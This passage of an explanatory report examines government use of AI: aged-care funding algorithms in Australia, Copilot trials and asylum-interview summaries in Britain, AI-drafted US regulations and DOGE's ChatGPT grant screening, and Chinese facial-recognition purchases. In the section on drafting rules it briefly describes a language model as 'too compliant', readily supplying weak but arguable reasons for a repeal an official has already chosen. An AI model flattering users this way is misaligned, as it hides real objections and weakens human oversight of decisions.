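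The committee had heard about many problems besides the algorithm. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool alongside long waits, rising prices and the structure of co-payments, and warned that together they were too often speeding up older people's decline. At the end of June, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help. An override could move someone to a higher level or up the queue, but unless the budget and the supply of carers also grew, someone else would wait longer.

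Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, have accepted that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right". They have announced an independent review of how the algorithms set funding and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027. So far, the government has added a pathway for motor neurone disease, published some of the formulas and promised a referral route. Assessors still cannot change a funding level themselves.

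### The same question in disability support

Australia may extend automated decisions to disability support before that review reports. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The government's NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026 included a proposal to let computers make evaluative determinations, which require a judgement about someone's circumstances and not just a calculation.

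PWDA, an organisation that represents disabled Australians, asked the government to reconsider, citing both Robodebt and aged care. Its interim president, Jarrod Sandell-Hay, warned against "a RoboNDIS Royal Commission". He objected in particular to the government planning to automate decisions while counting on billions of dollars in savings from disability support. Aged care is a closer precedent than Robodebt, because the law prevents aged-care staff from correcting the algorithm's result. Robodebt applied an unlawful calculation, whereas this bill would give computer decisions a legal basis.

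The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026* confirms that the bill has now passed both houses. When the Senate passed it, Butler said in *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate* that it included changes to clarify how support determinations work and safeguards for people who need continuous 24-hour care. The bill's passage does not show that the proposal on computer decisions survived unchanged. Even if it did, its effect on staff may depend on rules and guidance that officials write later. This happened in aged care, where the department's manual spelled out a ban on overriding the algorithm that, as Scarr pointed out, rule 81-10 doesn't mention.

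## AI assistants in the British civil service

Some British civil servants use Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant built on large language models, to draft documents, summarise meetings and search files in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Copilot doesn't decide anyone's claim, and civil servants can ignore anything it writes, whereas Australian aged-care assessors must accept their algorithm's result. The British government has published several evaluations of Copilot, so it is a good place to look for the efficiency gains that governments hope to get from AI. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses similar technology for the more delicate task of summarising interviews with people who have asked for asylum.

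### Twenty-six minutes a day

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, twelve government organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Each person picked a range for the time they saved on an average day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes. That is about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day, or 13 days a year. 82% of respondents said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

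The trial had no comparison group, so users had to guess how long the work would have taken without Copilot. Survey respondents were probably also keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while usage logs show around a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not respond saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 licences would be about nine minutes. The true figure may well lie between nine and 26 minutes, provided respondents judged their own savings correctly.

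Even a perfect measure of saved time would not measure output. An official who writes a briefing in one hour instead of two might use the spare hour to deal with another case, or to write a second briefing that nobody needed. If Copilot makes her emails longer, ten colleagues may each spend two more minutes reading them. To know whether the public gained anything, a department has to count the letters it answered or the claims it decided, and check whether the answers were right.

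### Looking for an effect on productivity

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) examined a pilot with 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week and received 300 usable diaries. For each task, participants recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it.

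The analysts then corrected the estimates by counting time as lost if someone had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was there. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. Drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours saved.

The department also watched six people work with Copilot and five work without it. A second analyst, who didn't know which people had used Copilot, marked the results out of five.

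| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few for firm conclusions, and their skills may have differed. But the Excel result gives reason for caution about self-reports, because the diaries had shown time savings on data analysis while the people under observation were slower and less accurate. The result for summaries is encouraging and matters for the asylum tool.

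The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either. The department could have missed an improvement, because it collected little data on productivity, which was not a key aim of the evaluation.

### A larger comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues without it. Both groups reported on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The main estimate is that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 22.

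Without statistical adjustment, the saving was 10 minutes. It stayed between 10 and 12 as the analysts adjusted for business area, grade, age and job, then rose to 19 when they adjusted for interest in AI. They attribute this rise to enthusiasts spending longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of the time Copilot saves them. This could be right, but managers and colleagues had steered licences towards willing staff, and the department asked staff about their interest in AI only after they had used Copilot for months. If using Copilot made people more interested in AI, adjusting for interest could distort the estimate.

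The unit of the headline figure is also odd. The savings on the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching, and they average 19 minutes but add up to 155. The headline figure therefore seems to be the saving on an average task, and the total for the day would be more than two and a half hours. This is hard to believe when only 30% of users said they saved more than one hour a day. The survey probably shows that users felt they spent less time on routine work than their colleagues did, but not how much less.

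The trial covered head-office staff, not Jobcentre staff. Of those who saved time, 89% said they had used at least some of it for other work. The trial can't show whether anyone got a benefit decision sooner.

### How Consult sorts what the public says

Government consultations can attract thousands of written answers, and ministers rarely read them all. Consult, a tool built by the government's own AI team, uses a language model to sort them by theme. The tool proposes a list of themes from the answers to a question, and officials edit the list. It then assigns each answer to one or more themes so that the answers on each theme can be counted. In an early test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, human analysts checked how the tool had sorted the answers.

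One common way to score such a check is to measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's labels that the analyst also gave, and recall is the share of the analyst's labels that the program also gave. If the analyst files a response under "safety" and "cost" while the program chooses "safety" and "training", precision and recall are both one half. Analysts also disagree with each other, so the fair standard for the program is how often two analysts would agree.

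A high score still doesn't show whether the list of themes was a good one. Imagine that 1,000 people respond to a plan to close local driving-test centres. Three hundred complain about fees, and 400 others complain about travel, 150 because they can't afford the journey, 130 because they are disabled and 120 because they have no bus. If the list has one theme called "travel", the minister hears that travel is the main concern. If it splits travel into three themes, fees come first and the most common travel problem gets half as many mentions, even though every label is correct in both versions.

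Counting also hides the rare response that matters most, such as a letter from the one lawyer who noticed that the plan is illegal. Human analysts make the same choices and can make the same mistakes, usually under time pressure. But officials can rerun a program with a different list in an afternoon and see whether the ranking changes. If they publish both the list and the responses, outsiders can do the same.

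### Summaries of asylum interviews

A British asylum caseworker decides whether a person would be in danger if sent home. She reads the interview transcript, which can be 50 pages or longer, checks it against official notes on the country and writes a decision. The Home Office has given her two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript into a short summary, and Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that answers questions about the country notes.

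Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the search tool was fully in use by July 2025 and that the summary tool followed in April 2026. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o. The briefing calls on the government to suspend both tools. Alsherif campaigns for the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation.

The documented pressure to use these assistants is efficiency. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that pilot caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. This was a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. A separate pilot of the search tool found a saving of 37 minutes per case. The caseworkers logged the times themselves, but using a comparison group working on real cases is still better than asking users to imagine their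 job without the tool.

Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested how people work with summaries that an expert has already checked, but the tool is now used without that check.

Even when the summaries had been checked, about six of the 26 survey respondents (23%) were not fully confident in what they read. Some users also complained that the summaries lacked references to the transcript. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot simple, but without them a caseworker who doubts a sentence has to search 50 pages for its source.

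### Can a caseworker save time and still read everything?

Norris, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide (*Asylum*, 2026). In its quality checks, the department assesses whether they have considered every document. Alsherif and Deen object that nobody requires caseworkers to compare the AI summary with the transcript.

If caseworkers do read everything, it isn't obvious how the summary saves 23 minutes. It may work as a refresher. A caseworker who returns to a file after some weeks can use it to recall the claim without starting again, and people in the pilot described using it that way. This would be a real saving at little risk. Alternatively, people may read the transcript faster, or skip parts, because they think they know what it contains. The pilot recorded time but not how much of the transcript people read, so its results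 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Details matter a lot in these cases because caseworkers often decide whether to believe someone by looking for contradictions. Suppose a woman says in her interview that soldiers detained her "in March, I think, it was still cold". The summary gives the date as March, but a hospital letter in her file gives a date in April. A caseworker who remembers the transcript sees an honest person who was unsure of the month, while one who relies on the summary sees a contradiction. A reviewer could easily pass the summary because it contains no false statement.

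Lawyers instructed by the Open Rights Group made a similar point in a March 2026 opinion. They argued, as quoted by the immigration law website EIN, that the tools "create new text" for the caseworker instead of just organising what is already there. They concluded that the tools are probably unlawful, though no court has ruled on this.

### What the pilot could have detected

The Home Office concluded that the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality". It had put a sample of decisions through its normal quality check, and similar proportions passed with and without the tool. It didn't publish the sample size.

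It also found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and reported that the numbers were too small to test every group. The pilot logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without, which is also too few to detect anything but a large change in overall outcomes. If caseworkers normally grant about half of all claims, a comparison of that size would reliably detect only a change of about 16 percentage points or more. A tool that lowered the grant rate from 50% to 42% would probably have gone unnoticed, although eight people in every hundred would have received a different decision.

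The department asked 11 caseworkers about over-reliance, and none thought the summary had influenced their decisions. They may have been right, but if a summary leaves out a fact and the caseworker also misses it in the transcript, she cannot know whether it would have changed her mind.

### Errors after the rollout

After the Home Office's AI tool for summarising asylum interviews went live, specialists stopped checking every summary. They checked 0.3% of those produced between April and July, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation with help from two members of parliament. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 summaries failed the department's checks.

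That is 22%, against 9% in the pilot. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate is likely between about 16% and 28%, so chance alone doesn't explain the increase. A change in standards might explain it. The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, and a summary that fails today might have passed in 2024. A failed summary also doesn't necessarily mean a wrong decision, since a caseworker who reads the transcript can catch the mistake. But the department removed the faulty summaries it found in the pilot, whereas it now doesn't check the vast majority of summaries.

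Applicants are best placed to find errors in the summary of their own interview. They can correct the transcript, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that it uses AI or show them the summary. Giving them a copy would cost almost nothing. It might slow some cases down, because applicants and their lawyers would argue about the wording, but resolving this before the decision usually costs less than an appeal.

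The Home Office has not withdrawn or suspended either of its OpenAI-based asylum tools. It says they can't be used in isolation and has promised updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The independent inspector of borders and immigration found last year that one of the tools varied in effectiveness and reliability, and has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing what to inspect next year.

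### The case for the tools

Someone who waits a year for an asylum decision can't plan their life, and the government usually pays for their housing while they wait. If the two time savings can be added together, the tools save an hour per case, or about 135 working days over 1,000 cases. The department could use that time to make more decisions or to work on difficult cases.

Whether faster first decisions shorten queues depends on appeals, because refused applicants reach the appeals queue sooner. More than 150,000 asylum and immigration appeals were waiting in August 2026, and the average wait was 67 weeks, according to the Home Office's *Asylum appeals target launched for faster removals* (2026). If each extra appeal took 20 hours of official time (an invented figure), one more appeal for every 20 cases would use up all the time the tools had saved.

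The tools could also make decisions more consistent. A new caseworker may not know that a relevant country note exists, and the search tool can find it. In the pilot, users said that 82% of their queries got sufficient information and references, and the tool's design requires them to open the full note before relying on it. Summaries are less likely to improve consistency, because a language model can summarise the same interview differently each time. Illingworth reconstructed the Home Office's unpublished prompt and ran it a hundred times to show how the output changed. The real prompt may produce more stable output, but nobody outside the department can check.

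AI assistants could plausibly give staff more time for hard cases, but staff will still have to make the difficult judgements themselves. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested language models on the case notes of a Canadian child-welfare agency. The models could help track whether a family was making progress towards its agreed goals, but they failed to spot cases whose course called for a social worker's judgement, where staff most wanted help.

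So far these tools are assistants rather than agents. The Copilot trial included some experiments with agents, which struggled to identify exactly which documents their answers were based on. An agent with that fault could draft an asylum refusal that nobody could trace to its evidence. The more immediate change would be for the existing tool to draft the decision as well as the summary. The caseworker would still sign the decision, but she would start from the tool's conclusion.

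### How to find out whether decisions change

The Home Office could use the test suggested for the invented benefit office, withholding summaries in a random half of cases and comparing how often caseworkers grant asylum with and without them. It would need about 1,560 cases in each group to reliably detect a fall in the grant rate from 50% to 45%. Since the Open Rights Group reports that the tools are now part of every asylum decision, finding 3,120 cases would not take long, though getting results for a single nationality would take more cases.

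A difference in grant rates would show that the summaries alter decisions, but not whether they make them better or worse. Appeals alone can't settle that, because nobody appeals against a mistaken grant. Experienced caseworkers would have to reassess a sample of grants and refusals blind, from the full transcripts.

Equal grant rates wouldn't be completely reassuring either, because the totals would still match if summaries led to 50 wrong refusals and 50 wrong grants. The department could test for such errors by taking interviews in which one fact clearly matters, leaving that fact out of the summary, and checking whether it appears in the caseworker's written reasons. It would have to use closed cases, so that no applicant's safety depended on the result.

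## Drafting United States regulations with AI

American federal agencies have begun using large language models to draft regulations and sort the public's comments on them, while working with fewer staff than before and trying to repeal many rules. Errors in this work can do wider harm than a faulty summary of one applicant's asylum interview, because a regulation applies to every airline, railway or hospital it covers, often for years.

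### How an agency makes a rule

Congress writes statutes in fairly general terms and leaves agencies to fill in details, such as how often a railway has to inspect its brakes. The resulting regulations, also called rules, are binding law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally goes through these steps:

1. Lawyers, engineers and economists at the agency study a problem and draft a proposal, which political appointees approve. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the more important ones. The agency then publishes the proposal with the technical studies and data behind it.
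2. Anyone may send written comments.
3. The agency considers the comments, answers the significant ones and publishes the final text, with a preamble that explains its reasons.
4. People or companies affected by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The judge in such a case asks whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and gave reasons that fit the evidence, not whether the rule is the best one. An agency that repeals a rule must follow the same steps and give the same kind of reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Department of Transportation's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because officials had never considered requiring airbags alone.

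AI has entered the first three steps. According to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify rules to repeal and draft the repeal documents. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report from August, gives two examples from the comment stage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The Department of Transportation also has the most ambitious known plan for drafting.

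### Twenty minutes for a draft

In December 2025 the department showed more than 100 employees how Google's language model Gemini could write rules. The news organisation ProPublica described the department's plan to draft rules with Gemini in a January 2026 report, using department records and interviews with six staff members. At the demonstration, someone in the audience suggested a topic, the presenter typed in keywords, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

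The presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, according to one person who was there. It isn't clear how anyone would measure that share. If it refers to the number of words, the rest could contain every safety limit and exemption.

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days for turning an idea into a complete draft ready for White House review. He thought getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to the meeting notes, he said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone."

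The department's main argument for the plan is speed, since a complex rule can take months or years to write. An agency lawyer told colleagues that the tools would help them do their jobs "better and faster". The presenter said that most of what goes into preambles is "word salad" and that Gemini could write it as well as anyone. He expected staff to catch any false statements.

This argument has some merit. A safety rule that takes three years to write leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and preambles contain a lot of standard text. "Good enough" may also be a sensible standard for correcting an outdated reference, but it is a poor one for rules that keep gas pipelines from exploding. Zerzan did not distinguish between the two in the remarks that ProPublica quotes.

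Several employees were alarmed. They said that writing a rule takes expertise in the subject and in existing statutes, regulations and court decisions, and that a mistake could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One concluded that the staff's future job would be to proofread the AI's work. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules.

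Most of the staff who spoke to ProPublica were critics of the plan, and the department did not respond to the outlet's questions. Zerzan's remarks are better evidence because they come from notes of the meeting, but he may have exaggerated the department's progress. He called the department the "point of the spear" of federal AI use, but two technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one thought the claim was largely marketing.

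### A tool for choosing rules to repeal

The idea of using AI to cut regulation is older than the department's plan. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation in which the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The AI program would draft all the documents, and government lawyers would edit them.

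The consumer group Public Citizen describes a tool, the SweetREX Deregulation AI Plan Builder, that could handle almost the whole process of repealing regulations. It would identify rules to repeal, using criteria based on President Trump's order to rescind rules that agency heads consider unlawful. It would then draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule. It could also draft a "direct final rule", which takes effect without the usual round of comments unless somebody objects. Each agency would choose how much human oversight to apply.

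Public Citizen, which opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, based its description on reports of what the administration planned. But at least two agencies, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, have used SweetREX, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. The post points out that private contractors develop much of the government's AI. Rulemaking law requires openness, but the government's purchasing rules favour quick commercial deals that often include no thorough audit of how a system works.

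Choosing which rules to repeal is like choosing which benefit claims to check, as the Dutch risk model did, except that a wrongly selected rule should still go through public comment. It is hard to check a model's judgment that a rule is "unlawful". Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, notes that a government lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule fits the holding of one court case, but checking a claim that the rule fits all relevant cases could take as long as doing the research from scratch. A tool that sorts thousands of rules by legality makes many of these broader claims.

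The administration has strong reasons to want fast drafting. An early executive order directed agencies to eliminate ten existing rules for each new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. By July 2026 the government was planning more than 3,300 rulemaking actions, the most in a decade, according to American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The Department of Transportation was among the most active agencies in deregulation.

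Competition with other countries is mostly in the background in this case. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race that America has to win, but it tells agencies to adopt AI faster so that they can serve the public with greater "efficiency and effectiveness". Nobody at the Department of Transportation is reported to have said that writing rules more slowly would help China.

### Nobody outside knows which rules used AI

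By July 2026, concern was growing that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend, according to *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026). But no agency appears to have named a published rule that it drafted with AI. The closest known example is a Federal Aviation Administration rule that the Department of Transportation had drafted with AI, according to a staff member briefed on the matter. The rule was still unpublished in January, and ProPublica's report did not identify it.

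Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes that agencies are using AI to write regulations but don't acknowledge it in specific cases, and that readers can't reliably recognise the text (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Someone who wants to challenge a rule because AI wrote it would first have to find out that AI wrote it. Courts make this harder by applying the presumption of regularity, under which they assume officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise.

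A 2022 law requires agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. These lists can show that a department sorts comments with AI, but a person whose comment went unanswered still can't tell whether a program read it.

The lists can also make AI use look more advanced than it is. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2025 inventory has 82 numbered items, including uses the agency has retired or not yet started. Many current uses are routine, such as scheduling and comparing documents, and the agency classed only one deployed use as "high-impact", the federal category for AI with serious consequences. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) calls the agency's adoption of AI "much more aspirational than real". Outsiders may therefore believe an agency that overstates its use of AI, or miss AI that an agency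 uses without saying so.

In October 2025 Student Defense, a legal organisation that represents students, sued the Department of Education to make it disclose whether it had used AI to review and answer comments on its rules.

### The ruling on ChatGPT and the humanities grants

No court is known to have decided whether drafting a regulation with AI makes it arbitrary or capricious. The former officials in Bloomberg's report warned only that courts might overturn such rules. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes the closest ruling, a May 2026 decision about grants.

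In 2025 two young DOGE staff members arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and films. They fed ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience for visitors. It also flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted all of the results when it terminated more than 1,400 grants.

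The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had not tainted the final decisions. The court disagreed because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. It ruled that "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes" and found the terminations unconstitutional.

The ruling makes it harder for officials to blame a program for reasons they have adopted. It doesn't establish how much work an official has to do before signing an AI-drafted rule, because the court was applying the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The case also depended on unusually clear evidence. The prompt and the answers, which came out in the litigation, stated the discriminatory reasons more openly than a polished preamble usually would.

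### Fewer people to check more text

When ProPublica published its report, the Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers. The government had cut its workforce for other reasons and then turned to AI to get through the remaining work, whereas in the invented benefit office the layoffs came after AI. Government Executive (2025) reported that many technology employees had also lost their jobs or left, so the government was losing the people best able to supervise AI.

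An agency that loses a few staff can still review its rules properly. Suppose an office has ten rule writers who each work 240 days a year. One person takes 60 days to write a rule without AI, or 15 days to properly review one that AI has drafted. The office could therefore produce 40 rules a year without AI, or 160 with AI and proper review. If its leaders demand 400, each draft gets only six days, so the target, rather than the AI, prevents proper review. Ascher recommends that agencies generate only as much text as their staff can check.

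Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, has spoken more openly than any other official about dropping human review, though he was not discussing drafting regulations. At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, he called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

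Rojas wanted AI agents on government networks to have "minimal privileges". He would let them run without a person only if the agency had a good system for managing risk and had analysed and protected its networks. The agency would then monitor the tools continuously. He also called for more regulation of AI. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people in the loop.

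The remark is still the clearest example so far of the efficiency pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An official says that earlier cuts have made human review unaffordable, and treats this as a reason to redesign the work around AI. But it is one person's view about IT systems, and it doesn't show that any agency has stopped reviewing its regulations. Continuous monitoring is also a more plausible substitute for human review on a network than in rulemaking, because software can flag an agent that opens a file it shouldn't, whereas nothing comparable flags a preamble that leaves out an inconvenient study.

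### Does the first draft settle the rule?

Suppose an official asks a model to draft a rule on inspecting railway brakes. The draft requires an inspection every 90 days and exempts small operators. Her colleagues spend a week arguing about the exemption, but nobody asks why the interval is 90 days instead of 60, because the number looks normal and none of them chose it. The model's proposal becomes the decision, as happened with the Ming secretaries' slips. If an engineer had written the draft, the officials could have asked her why she chose 90 days. The model may have produced that number because older rules on similar subjects used it. Ascher warns that past writing about a problem may well shape what a model produces.

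A model can also be too compliant, and will often supply weak but arguable reasons on request. An official who has already decided to repeal the brake rule can get twenty pages of reasons from the model. She is still making the decision, but she no longer has to persuade the engineer who thinks the repeal is dangerous and might have stopped her.

The humanities grants look more like this second case. DOGE staff chose the criterion, ChatGPT applied it crudely, and the endowment's specialists lost influence. That fits the control pressure, since AI let a few political staff do work that would otherwise have required many career officials to cooperate. It doesn't prove that anyone adopted ChatGPT to avoid needing their cooperation.

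The preamble matters more than the phrase "word salad" suggests. Few members of the public read it, but judges do, because it contains the reasons they have to assess. Writing it also forces staff to notice weak reasons. Ascher quotes Dooling's warning that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Broughel (2026), an economist who studies regulation, argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications instead of better decisions.

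This would weaken court review in particular. A long, detailed preamble used to be decent evidence that somebody had thought about the problem, because it took a lot of work to produce. Another post on Notice & Comment describes a hypothetical housing rule for which AI drafts the notice and the replies to comments. The public might find the process more responsive than usual, with a more detailed notice and more individual replies, and never realize that AI had written them.

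### Twenty thousand comments and fifteen objections

Agencies have good reason to want help with public comments. *Don't Believe the Hype*, a Public Citizen memo (Skerry, 2026), reports that a regional air-pollution authority in Southern California recently received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances, and then rejected the plan. No office can carefully consider each of that many comments for every rule it proposes.

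Like the British tool Consult, a program that sorts comments by whether they support a rule can hide the most important one. For example, a scientist might write in support of a rule but mention that the agency has miscalculated the number of lives the rule would save. The consequences are more serious in the United States, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment.

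Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments, and 15 of them each raise a different objection that it has to answer. Staff check the program's work on a random sample of 500. Each of the 15 comments has a 2.5% chance of being in the sample, so there is a 68% chance that the sample contains none of them. Staff could therefore find that the program sorts ordinary comments almost perfectly without learning how it handles the ones that could get the rule overturned.

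Ascher suggests two better tests. Staff could run the program on the comments from an old rule and compare the results with the agency's own earlier analysis, or they could pick out some significant comments and see whether the program finds them. But the program would have to be very accurate to catch every significant comment. If it catches each one 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it has only a 21% chance of catching 15 out of 15. At 99%, the chance is 86%.

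Tired human readers miss objections too, and nobody seems to have published how often they do. An agency could also have staff read every long or technical comment in full and leave only the form letters to the program. That would save less time, but people would read the comments where missing an objection would do the most harm.

### Officials sign and courts check

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that it has never mattered legally who writes the first draft. Senior officials have always signed documents they did not write and managed staff who make mistakes. Ascher accepts that none of the risks is entirely new. The old process was not transparent either, since the public usually doesn't know which employees worked on a rule or whether an outside interest supplied some of its wording. AI could also improve the process. An article from the National Academy of Public Administration suggests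 that it could find duplication between rules, and that machine-readable text could help people find the parts of a rule that concern them.

Courts are also a check on careless work. A company that stands to lose millions from a rule can pay lawyers to look up every source in the preamble, and an invented study would seriously embarrass the agency. Another article on Notice & Comment argues that existing law already requires an agency to explain how it chose and prompted its model, how it checked the results and why it considers the results reliable. On this view, approving the output without scrutiny would be arbitrary and capricious. No court has yet adopted that argument for a language model, and judges can apply it only if they know the agency used one.

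The reply works better for mistakes that leave a trace, such as a false citation or an unanswered comment, than for the 90-day interval. An agency can easily produce a reasonable-sounding explanation afterward for why it chose 90 days, particularly with a language model's help. Many rules never reach a judge, and a judge who does review the rule will probably accept the explanation, because judges are not supposed to choose the best number.

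An official who knows what she wants, gives the model detailed instructions and checks the result still makes the decision herself. The model's draft determines the outcome when she can't realistically check it or hasn't formed her own view on the point. Skerry thinks that proper checking would usually take longer than having experts write the rule, but offers no measurements. That seems too pessimistic for citations. If a preamble cites 400 sources and each takes ten minutes to look up, one lawyer can check them all in about nine working days, well within Zerzan's 30. It is much harder to predict how long it would take to find sources that the draft should have cited but didn't.

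An agency could make the difference visible by publishing the prompts and the first draft with the proposal. Ascher already wants officials who review a draft to see the prompts behind it. If the public could see them too, a commenter could point out that the 90 days came from the model and that nobody had analysed any alternative. The agency would then have to answer that comment before issuing the final rule.

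Without such records, mistakes go uncorrected until someone sues. A judge who rejects a rule usually sends it back to the agency to rewrite, and throwing out a repeal can bring the old rule back into force. The agency then needs lawyers and engineers who understand the subject well enough to do the work properly, but the Department of Transportation has been losing its lawyers.

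## AI in Chinese courts, policing and the supervision of officials

The staff who used ChatGPT to cancel American humanities grants no longer needed the endowment's specialists to cooperate. Chinese authorities openly pursue this kind of control over officials. The top court and the Communist Party's discipline bodies use AI to supervise judges and other officials, while the police use it to watch the population. A national government can have one kind of control without the other. For example, it might be able to identify everyone at a protest and still not know how a county government spent the money for a road.

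### Protests, thunderstorms and facial recognition

The most careful study of control over the population is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), by four economists. Using a database of events extracted from news reports, they counted 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, including protests, demands (such as for a change of policy) and threats (such as to boycott). Among almost three million government contracts, they also found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of facial-recognition software.

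The average prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had 2.4 episodes of unrest and signed 1.7 of these contracts per quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 episodes), the number of contracts in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations (roughly 0.7 of a contract).

Unrest may not have caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city could have both more protests and more money for software. The economists therefore used the weather to predict unrest, because it affects whether people protest but police cannot control it. They started with 18 measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility. With a statistical procedure, they then chose the combinations that best predicted unrest in a prefecture, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Police also bought more software after the unrest that this method predicted, and the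 estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Measuring whether the software reduces unrest is harder. Places with a lot of unrest buy a lot of software, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protests. The economists instead looked at how much unrest followed weather that favours it. The effect of the weather was about a quarter smaller where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI than average. The reduction was more than half for a similar increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which counts against the explanation that well-run cities have less unrest and also buy more technology.

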